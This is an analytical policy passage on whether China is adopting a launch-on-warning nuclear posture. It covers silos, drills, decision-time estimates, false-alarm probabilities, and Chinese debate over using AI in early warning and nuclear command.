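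According to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), the list of improvements "falls short of confirming" the American claim that China is preparing to launch on warning. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks China is strengthening a defensive posture it has held for decades. The wording is consistent with that view, but also with a decision to launch before impact.

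### Fu Cong's objection

The clearest official statement about launch on warning opposes it. In a keynote speech in Shenzhen on 16 October 2019, Fu, then the Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, called on all nuclear-weapon states to abandon "the launch-on-warning strategy" (Fu, 2019, *Maintaining Global Strategic Stability, Reducing Risks of Nuclear Conflicts*). He listed it alongside pre-emptive nuclear use and the development of low-yield warheads. China's state broadcaster, CGTN, covered the speech and Fu's commitment to no first use in *China calls for reducing nuclear risks and maintaining global stability* (2019).

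When asked about the Academy of Military Science's idea, Fu went further and said he thought such a posture would be incompatible with no first use (Kulacki 2019, *China Rejects Policy of Nuclear Launch on Warning of an Incoming Attack*).

The Chinese text of the speech uses 预警即发射 (roughly "launch as soon as there is a warning") rather than 预警反击 (early-warning counterstrike). A Chinese official could argue that the two are different, since early-warning counterstrike, as described in the 2013 book, requires China to establish first that an attack is real. But Fu's answer makes that argument harder to sustain, because the question was about the academy's own proposal.

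There are still reasons not to treat his statement as decisive. The Foreign Ministry does not command the missiles, and Fu gave the answer as his own view. He also told the audience he was unaware that Putin had announced 13 days earlier that Russia was helping China build a warning system. If that was true, he may not have known much about the military's plans. He added that such a project would not mean China was changing its nuclear policy. A former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory told Kulacki the same thing privately.

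Fu also spoke before China built its new silo fields. In the 2025 white paper's passage on reducing nuclear risks, the government asks nuclear-weapon states to give up deterrence based on first use but does not repeat his demand about launch on warning. It may have wanted to avoid criticising a posture it was considering, or it may have seen no need to repeat the point.

### Whether launching before impact is first use

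The academy's scholars argued in 2013 that an early-warning counterstrike is not first use because the enemy has already launched, and the definition in the Rocket Force papers implies the same.

The timing supports them if the attack is real and nuclear. Suppose China fires 20 minutes after an American launch and both sides' missiles take about half an hour to arrive. The American warheads would then explode about 20 minutes before the Chinese ones. The answer changes if China has misjudged what is coming:

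| What caused the warning | Who launches nuclear missiles first | Whose warheads explode first |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack | The enemy | The enemy's |
| A conventional missile attack | China | China's |
| Glare or a software fault | China | China's |

China would therefore have kept its pledge only if the warning was correct, which it could not know for certain until the missiles arrived. Zhao raised the possibility in 2015 that China might detect incoming missiles without knowing whether they carried conventional or nuclear warheads, or whether they were aimed at its nuclear forces or at other military targets nearby. The 2013 book demands proof of a nuclear launch, but China could not have that proof before the missiles arrived.

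China's position on conventional attacks is also less clear than the pledge suggests. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces. If that is still the policy, Chinese leaders might show less restraint in response to a conventional strike on the silos than Fu's interpretation requires.

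Cheng calls early-warning counterstrike "another caveat" to no first use. This seems right, since a planner could intend to keep the pledge and still break it because of a sensor error. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired major general who supports the pledge, writes that only a minority in China wants to abandon it. Part of the posture's appeal may be that it lets people who worry about a disarming strike support a faster response without openly joining that minority.

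### Silos, drills and missile tests

Since March 2020 China has been building three fields of silos for solid-fuel missiles in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The U.S. Department of Defense writes in its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) that China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of these silos, and that the missiles are "very likely intended to support" an early-warning counterstrike.

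Outsiders have not been able to confirm the loading. Kristensen and colleagues examined images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three fields, though China could have loaded missiles when no commercial satellite was overhead. The researchers can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, so their own estimate of about 620 does not independently confirm that the silos are armed.

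A missile in a silo may also not be ready to fire. American intelligence found in early 2024 that some silo lids did not work properly, which it blamed on corruption. That April and May, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs. Whether the missiles have warheads attached is a bigger question. Brigade staff probably attach them at the silo fields, and underground facilities there might hold them. Keeping warheads nearby would save transport time, but crews would still have to attach them before an attack.

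The Rocket Force keeps some units closer to launch than others. The Pentagon's 2024 report describes "high alert duty" drills in which a missile battalion has to be ready to launch rapidly, and exercises that combine warning of a nuclear strike with a launch-on-warning response. If the account of the exercises is accurate, the Rocket Force is rehearsing the whole sequence from warning to launch, which is stronger evidence of an early-warning counterstrike posture than the alert drills alone. The Pentagon has not published the intelligence behind this account.

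Chinese military media described a related exercise in November 2021. A launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to "launch on the spot". Kristensen and colleagues see this as practice for launch on warning. However, the report did not specify whether the unit was nuclear or conventional. A battalion commander may not launch nuclear missiles on his own initiative, so the account fits a conventional unit better, unless the exercise assumed that a launch order had already arrived.

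In other exercises, the Rocket Force rehearses the traditional plan of retaliating after a nuclear strike. Cheng cites Zhao's finding that crews in launch drills assume such a strike has already happened and practise working amid radioactive contamination. The force appears to be training for both this kind of retaliation and early-warning counterstrike.

The missile tests of 2024 are also open to interpretation. The September launch into the Pacific was China's first test of an intercontinental missile over the open ocean since 1980. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, suggested that it might have simulated an early-warning counterstrike. The Department says, more convincingly, that China wanted to check the missile over its full range and practise a launch meant to deter an enemy during a crisis. China had notified several governments beforehand, so the test shows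 little about how quickly the crew could have reacted to a warning.

The December test is more relevant. The Department takes the quick series of launches as a sign that China can fire many silo missiles rapidly. An early-warning counterstrike would require this ability, though it is also useful for overwhelming missile defences. The crews had presumably prepared for the test, and they would have less time to do so in a surprise attack.

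### Yang Chengjun's claim

According to Chinascope's *Has China Developed a Nuclear Missile Early Warning System?*, a retired officer claimed in May 2020 that China could already detect a nuclear missile attack within minutes and counterattack before the missiles landed. The officer, Yang Chengjun, had served for years in the missile force and made the claim in the magazine *Motherland*. Chinascope was summarising a Japanese news agency's report from August 2020.

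Yang's background makes the claim worth considering, but there are good reasons to doubt it. He also wrote that China's overall nuclear combat capability was not inferior to that of the United States or Russia. The Pentagon put China's stockpile that year at just over 200 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had thousands. In the article, he argued against hyping nuclear issues on the internet, so he may have wanted to reassure readers that China was already strong enough.

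Other evidence from 2020 suggests a less complete system. China probably had at most two or three warning satellites and had only just started building the new silo fields. In August, the chief designer of Russia's warning system said it was too early to speak of a full Chinese one. By then, China may have been able to detect some launches, and perhaps to fire a few missiles if it had already put them on alert. Yang's article suggests that a retired officer could discuss early-warning counterstrike openly, but it is weaker evidence that the Rocket Force could carry one out reliably.

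### What foreign analysts conclude

| Assessment | Date | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, as Cheng reports it | October 2024 | China is bringing its newer silos into an early-warning counterstrike posture |
| Logan and Saunders | July 2025 | China has the elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but does not appear to have shifted to one |
| U.S. Department of Defense | December 2025 | China "probably made progress" towards the capability in 2024 |
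| Cheng | December 2025 | China is "likely adopting" the posture |
| Kristensen and colleagues | July 2026 | The evidence does not necessarily show a formal shift |

Some of these judgments are compatible. The Department writes about "attempts to achieve" a capability and expects China to refine it and train for the rest of the decade, which implies that the work is unfinished. Cheng describes a process she thinks is under way. Logan and Saunders published their summary in November 2025, but the Institute for National Strategic Studies dates the study itself to July, so they may not have taken account of the loaded silos the Department reported in December.

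The Defense Intelligence Agency's judgment is harder to reconcile with theirs, because if China is already bringing silos into the posture, it has begun to shift to it. The agency may have secret evidence, such as intercepted orders, or it may treat the construction of quick-launch silos as sufficient evidence. Its public statement does not give the share of silos involved.

Zhao (2025) is also cautious, arguing in *China May Be Changing Its Nuclear Strategy* that China may be building what it needs to launch under attack.

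Kristensen and colleagues offer the best case against a formal shift to early-warning counterstrike. They argue that China could want silos and better warning so that it can disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, without planning to fire on warning. They also note that China has for decades had silo missiles that it would arm in a crisis and intend to launch before an attacker destroyed them. On this view, the new equipment makes an old intention easier to carry out. The change is then less dramatic, but the old intention also suggests that Chinese planners were never fully committed to waiting for incoming warheads to explode before launching.

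The assessments also share much of their evidence. Cheng relies on the Defense Intelligence Agency for the alert status of the silos and on the Pentagon for the radars. Kristensen and colleagues take the count of loaded silos from the Pentagon but note that they could not verify it. If American intelligence is wrong about the silos, several of these judgments become weaker.

China is probably preparing the option of an early-warning counterstrike and may already be able to carry out a limited one. The evidence that it has made this its standing plan is much weaker.

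### Choices China still has to make

China could adopt early-warning counterstrike for only part of its force. The silo missiles are the obvious candidates because they cannot move. If about 100 of them were ready to launch on warning, that would be roughly a fifth of the 475 Chinese intercontinental missile launchers that Kristensen and colleagues count. The Pentagon's 2024 report describes a similar division, with some units at heightened readiness and others keeping launchers, missiles and warheads apart.

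China could also adopt the posture only in a crisis, as Zhao recommended in 2015 if it adopted launch on warning at all. The Central Military Commission already raises the alert level in stages, and Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would leave time to attach warheads. Equipment may also have been a reason to limit the posture to crises. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Military Strategy*, a Chinese missile engineer explains that the missiles China had at the time were not designed for continuous alert. The newer solid-fuel missiles may be designed for it.

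However, attaching warheads during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. According to Cheng, the United States keeps its missiles on alert partly to avoid this problem. A permanent alert avoids the sudden change but requires China to trust its crews and equipment every day. That may be difficult for Xi Jinping, who has removed two Rocket Force commanders and many other officers. Kristensen and colleagues think these purges make him unlikely to hand warheads over to the military under normal circumstances.

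The same distrust affects who may order a launch. The 2025 white paper describes command as "highly centralized" and requires units to follow the Central Military Commission's orders exactly. Cheng expects Xi to be reluctant to let lower commanders launch without a new order. But if only Xi or a few others can give that order, the warning has to reach them within minutes, wherever they are. An attack that killed them or cut their communications could prevent retaliation. China could reduce that danger by naming successors or delegating authority in limited circumstances, but it has not disclosed whether it has done either.

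Finally, China has to decide whether its leaders could still wait for warheads to explode before retaliating. American policy lets the president wait, and Cheng considers the same choice open to China. Waiting would be easier if enough of China's missiles outside the new silos could survive an attack. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China may have assigned missiles to more than 300 intercontinental launchers, including the 100 or so new silos that it has reportedly loaded. Even if an attack destroyed all of those silos, the enemy would have to find and destroy about 200 other launchers, many of them mobile, as well as China's missile submarines.

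Early warning would help even if China waited until after an attack to retaliate. Zhao suggested in 2015 that China could use the minutes before impact to scatter its road-mobile missiles or move some missiles into deep tunnels. Missiles in silos would remain exposed, but the leadership could learn whether the attack was real and nuclear before deciding whether to retaliate.

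## How launching before impact raises the stakes of automated warning

If China waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, its leaders can find out whether an alarm was real before they fire. A missile from Montana takes about 32 minutes to reach Beijing, so if nothing has exploded after 40 minutes, the alarm was false. China may have moved some mobile missiles out of their shelters unnecessarily, but it has not fired any. If China launches before impact, its leaders have to rely on the warning alone. They learn whether it was right only when the enemy's warheads arrive or fail to arrive, and by then they cannot recall their own missiles.

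Missing a real attack would be less serious than starting a nuclear war by mistake. The explosions would reveal the attack, and China could retaliate with whatever survived, as it has traditionally planned to do. It would lose silo missiles that a timely launch could have saved, which might be a serious loss.

Waiting until after impact also gives leaders more time to establish who attacked and on what scale, which is harder to tell from early warning. For example, the track of a submarine-launched missile can show where in the ocean it was fired, but not whose submarine fired it.

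The danger depends more on the change to launching before impact than on the size of the arsenal. Gorgoń (2026) similarly argues in *Launch on warning* that China's sensors and command chain are better evidence of its changing doctrine than its growing number of warheads is.

### The minutes left for deciding

China does not publish how long its officers need to brief the leadership or launch a missile. The table below therefore combines the reported timing of China's satellites with an American launch time and an assumed five minutes for assessment and briefing. The American launch time is about seven minutes, measured from a president's decision until Minuteman missiles reach high altitude. It comes from a 1975 RAND report described in the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019).

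The submarine in the table is in the Philippine Sea, about 3,000 km from Beijing and 4,800 km from the silos at Hami. A coastal radar could see its missiles about four minutes after launch, so confirmation would come only about one minute after the satellite alert. For a missile from Montana, the radar horizon delays confirmation until about 16 minutes after launch.

| Minutes | Montana to Beijing | Submarine to Hami | Submarine to Beijing |
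|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 32 | 20 | 15 |
| Satellite detection and alert | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Radar confirmation | −12 | −1 | −1 |
| Assessment and briefing | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Launch | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| **Left for deciding** | **4** | **3** | **−2** |

If leaders acted on satellite warning alone, they would have 16 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack from Montana. Zhao estimated in 2015 that China's leaders would have about 15 minutes at most. The 2020 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace puts the time at "just several minutes", which is closer to the result with radar confirmation.

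The launch time could be shorter. Lewis writes in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* that the American launch process for land-based missiles takes two minutes. If China could match that and was willing to launch its missiles just before the enemy's warheads landed, its leaders would gain five minutes in every column. China's chain of command may be short enough for a quick launch. Saalman cites a report that expects nuclear orders to go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command between them. This would save time, but it would also remove people who might question an order.

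Even if launching took only two minutes, leaders in Beijing would have just three minutes to decide how to respond to a submarine attack on the capital. They could gain time by starting the briefing before radar had confirmed the attack. For a missile launched from Montana, this would give them up to nine minutes to decide instead of four. But officers would then have to call the leaders about every satellite alarm, including false ones.

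Artificial intelligence can shorten only some of these steps. A faster classifier might save two minutes on the satellite alert, but that would not help leaders who still had to wait for the radar. Software that prepared the briefing in three minutes instead of five would give leaders two more minutes in every column. Leaders willing to act without radar confirmation would therefore gain the most from automation, and they would also be taking the greatest risk.

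### How likely an alarm is to be true

Suppose a warning system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. This sounds very reliable, but whether leaders should believe an alarm also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day, then:

chance that an alarm is true = 0.99*a* / (0.99*a* + 0.0001 × (1 − *a*))

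In quiet times the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100,000 a day. Ten million such days would include about 100 attacks, of which the system would catch 99, and about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of the alarms would be true. In a crisis the chance might rise to 1 in 1,000 a day. Ten million crisis days would include about 10,000 attacks, of which the system would catch 9,900, and again about 1,000 false alarms. With the same sensors and software, 91% of the alarms would then be true.

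A false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis because leaders have good reason to believe it. Suppose each decade includes one 30-day crisis, and that leaders would launch in response to half of all alarms during a crisis but only one in a thousand at other times. Less than 1% of the false alarms would occur during crises, but they would account for about four-fifths of the risk of a mistaken launch.

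The false-alarm rate would probably also rise in a crisis, when the enemy might jam radars, conventional missiles might be in flight, and nervous officers might lower the detection threshold. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the share of alarms that were true would fall from 91% to half, but leaders who relied on the system's peacetime record would still assume it was 91%.

Even 91% may be too low to justify a launch. If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 100 times as bad as losing the chance to launch early, leaders should launch only when they are at least 99% sure. To reach 99% in the crisis example, the system could raise a false alarm on only one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. In quiet times, the limit would be one day in 10 million, or about once in 27,000 years. No developer could demonstrate such a rate by running the system and waiting. Two-sensor confirmation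 could greatly reduce the estimated rate, but only if the sensors rarely fail for the same reason.

A machine-learning model can make the problem worse by displaying a misleading number. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples so that it learns to recognise both. If they trained a warning system this way and did not correct its scores afterwards, the scores would assume that an attack is as likely as no attack. The system could then show 99.99% for an alarm that has only a 9% chance of being true. Developers can correct the score, but they first have to choose a value for the daily chance of attack, which is a political judgment for which the sensors supply no data.

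### What Chinese writers hope for and fear

Many Chinese writers are hopeful about AI in early warning. In a June 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, Richter describes a 2021 paper in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence*. The paper raises the concern that commanders will have too much information to make quick, well-informed decisions. It predicts that AI will sift the data and pick out false warnings, giving leaders more time. It also suggests that AI could propose responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats.

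Richter and Tom attribute similar hopes to a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in *Foreign Affairs Review*. This attribution calls for some caution because Richter had cited the article a year earlier in connection with drone swarms.

Other Chinese writers see benefits in better warning and reconnaissance. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, translate a passage predicting that AI could identify nuclear attacks "faster and more accurately" by cross-checking intelligence. According to a 2018 Tsinghua University report summarised by Saalman, better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when rival countries distrust each other. Saalman also cites a scholar at Dalian Maritime University who thought in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgments.

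These writers are probably right that AI could filter out some false alarms. More accurate warning would help China whether it launched before impact or waited, since even a country that waits needs to know when to move its mobile missiles. But their hope that AI would give leaders more time is less well founded, because software cannot lengthen a missile's flight or bring it above the radar horizon sooner.

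AI-generated options could speed up the decision too much. If the software started from a false alarm, all its options might be ways of retaliating, so the designers would have to include waiting as an option.

In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, wrote in the Shanghai news outlet *The Paper* that building AI into nuclear command systems would increase the risk of escalation. Richter's summary lists miscalculation, vulnerable systems and unintended escalation among Zhang's concerns. These dangers apply to any nuclear posture, but launching before impact leaves much less time to discover a mistake.

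Another Chinese observer, whom Richter does not name, argues that a shortage of good data could make AI unreliable in nuclear systems. This argument is very persuasive for missile warning, because the model would have the least real data on the situation where its reliability mattered most.

Deception is a further danger. A 2021 article in *PLA Daily* warned that an enemy could deliberately reveal or hide information to make an AI model draw the wrong conclusion. An enemy planning a first strike would want China's system to miss it and would gain nothing from a false alarm that provoked a Chinese launch, but a third party might want to provoke one. Richter reports Chinese concern that terrorists or other outsiders could use AI-assisted cyberattacks to set nuclear powers against each other.

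Such an attacker might succeed without breaking into the warning system. Richter cites Chinese experts who warn that fake videos or recordings of foreign leaders could mislead an intelligence service. In the example above, a convincing fake that raised the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would make leaders 91% confident in an alarm that warranted only 9% confidence.

In 2021, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that AI could help cyberattacks paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that leaders would feel pressure to use their weapons. The victim would have little time to detect the attack and work out who was responsible, especially if it planned to launch on warning. A country that waited for warheads to explode before retaliating could use that time to restore its systems.

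*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science also worry that AI will speed up American nuclear decisions. They think the United States could cut the process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This could leave China less time between the first sign of an American decision and the launch, though not after the launch, because the missiles would fly no faster. It could also make Chinese planners keener to keep their own missiles ready.

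Zhou Bo's 2024 warning about false alarms concerns higher readiness. Richter and Tom say he was criticising President Biden's nuclear posture and seemed to be indirectly criticising China's as well. Higher readiness means more alerts and exercises that a rival could misread, though it does not make a satellite more likely to mistake glare for a missile. Keeping warheads attached to missiles also removes a delay that could stop a mistaken launch. If crews need several hours to fetch and attach the warheads, nobody can launch on a false alarm that lasts half an hour.

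### Missed attacks or false alarms

The 904 Chinese technical writings that Richter and Tom mention come from a study by Lora Saalman, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2018. The study found that the writers worried mainly about missed attacks, which suggests that Chinese engineers might build systems that report attacks too readily.

The finding is now more than eight years old, and the writings were about AI in general, not only nuclear warning. In many military uses of AI, such as recognising a target for a missile, engineers naturally worry about failing to find something. That concern does not show that they would accept more false alarms in a nuclear system.

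Later work only partly supports the finding. The Air Force Early Warning Academy's papers on infrared satellites concentrate on false alarms, but the Rocket Force papers leave them out of their definition of early-warning counterstrike, and the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* hardly mentions them.

Strategists seem to have wider concerns than the engineers in the 2018 study. Saalman's 2026 survey reports that Chinese experts worry that AI could weaken deterrence, intensify escalation and lead to the misuse of nuclear weapons. The later evidence shows that Chinese specialists take false alarms seriously, but it doesn't show how the designers of a working system weigh them against missed attacks.

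That choice would matter a lot if China launched before impact. In the crisis example, raising the share of attacks caught from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance that an alarm was true only from 90.8% to 90.9%. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 99%. Catching more attacks could still be worthwhile for missile defence, but it would give leaders hardly any more reason to trust an alarm.

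### Tong Zhao's case and the reply

Tong Zhao has argued for more than a decade that China should be wary of launching before impact. In the opening of his August 2025 *Foreign Policy* article, reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/7/25* (2025), he calls launch under attack one of the Cold War's most dangerous nuclear practices. According to the article's abstract, he warns that the practice would put more pressure on Chinese leaders and could lead them to misinterpret a threat and escalate by mistake.

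Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says in its announcement of a seminar by Zhao that less time to decide would make technical and human errors more likely. The ability to launch promptly would also make those errors more serious, because a mistake could lead to a nuclear launch within minutes. In 2015 Zhao also said that if China kept warheads attached to its missiles, it would increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, a danger that does not depend on warning.

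Zhao's argument also depends on the benefit being small, because enough Chinese missiles would survive an attack anyway.

Supporters of launching before impact argue that it makes a country a less tempting target for a first strike, because an attacker gains little by hitting silos that may be empty when the warheads arrive. According to War on the Rocks, US policy is to keep a prompt-launch option partly to deter a surprise first strike. The policy also aims to maximise decision time, because a country prepared to launch before impact has more minutes to decide whether to do so if it can launch faster.

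American officers used a similar argument during the Cold War. A 1968 official history of Strategic Air Command, which the National Security Archive published in part, suggests that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles, which could have hit American silos before the crews launched. Zhao himself accepted in 2015 that launching on warning would make China's missiles more likely to survive and its deterrent more credible.

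The strength of this reply depends on how many missiles would survive if China waited. Suppose China has 100 armed silos and 200 other intercontinental launchers, which is close to foreign analysts' estimates, and each holds one missile. An attack destroys all the silos and half of the other launchers, and American missile defences can stop 20 missiles. Then 80 missiles would get through if China waited, and 180 if it launched the silo missiles early. Few attackers would accept being hit by 80 nuclear missiles, so launching early would add little deterrence.

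If the attacker could find and destroy 180 of the 200 other launchers, only 20 missiles would survive, and the defences could stop them all. Launching before impact would get 100 missiles through instead of none, which could make the difference between a credible deterrent and no deterrent.

A *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, summarised by Stanciuc, found concern that American AI could help detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, thinks China is expanding its arsenal mainly because it fears that too few missiles would survive an American attack. If AI makes mobile missiles easier to find, China will have a stronger reason to launch before impact, but the risk of AI errors in its warning system is a further reason not to.

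Some Chinese experts doubt that AI will expose the missiles so easily. Richter cites a 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies* arguing that drones with conventional weapons cannot easily destroy reinforced silos and would struggle to find launchers in remote mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean. If those experts are right, Zhao's case remains much stronger than the reply.

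The probability example gives a rough way to compare the two risks. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each day, a 30-day crisis carries about a 3% chance of a real attack. If leaders launched on half of all alarms, false alarms would add about a 0.15% chance of a mistaken launch. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the posture would have to prevent at least one real attack in 20 to be worthwhile. If false alarms were ten times as frequent during the crisis, it would have to prevent one in two. The values are invented, but they show that the posture could reduce or increase the risk of war, depending on the situation.

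China might also gain much of the deterrent effect without planning to launch early, because an attacker who sees infrared satellites, large radars and armed silos can't be sure that China will wait for explosions before launching. Chinese leaders who privately intended to wait would have to be willing to lose the silo missiles.

### What the pledges of human control cover

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a system that launches nuclear missiles without a human decision. The agreement was a statement by two leaders, not a treaty, and included no means of checking compliance.

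Under the statement, as Richter notes, a country could use AI to process warning data while a person still made the final choice. Software could classify a hot spot, match it to a radar track, calculate the chance of an attack and recommend a response. A leader would then have a few minutes to accept or reject the recommendation. This would satisfy the pledge's wording even if the leader had no practical way to check the software's work.

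American policy has gone further on paper. According to Saalman's summary, the United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover warning data, although the review does not specify what the human has to check. Saalman notes that the Trump administration did not publish its own review in 2025, so this policy may be changing.

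In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China calls for human control over "relevant weapon systems" but does not specifically mention nuclear ones. It had used the same phrase at the United Nations in 2021. The phrase is broader than the 2024 statement because it can include conventional weapons, but it is less clear about nuclear launch decisions. It may not cover warning at all, since satellites and radars are sensors, not weapons. The wording does not show that China has withdrawn the 2024 pledge. Saalman points out that China has never made clear what it means by "human control".

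Experts from both countries have tried to build on the 2024 principle. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes proposals from a US-Chinese dialogue that informs official discussions. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the experts fear that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network. Leaders in Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A pledge that a human will make the final decision would not prevent such an incident or help the person deciding to understand it.

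Hayes (2026), in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, proposes that nuclear-armed states share their procedures for avoiding and managing warning errors. China and the United States could do this without revealing radar ranges or classifier code. They could explain how an officer cancels a false alarm, or what the leader sees when satellite data indicate an attack but radar data do not.
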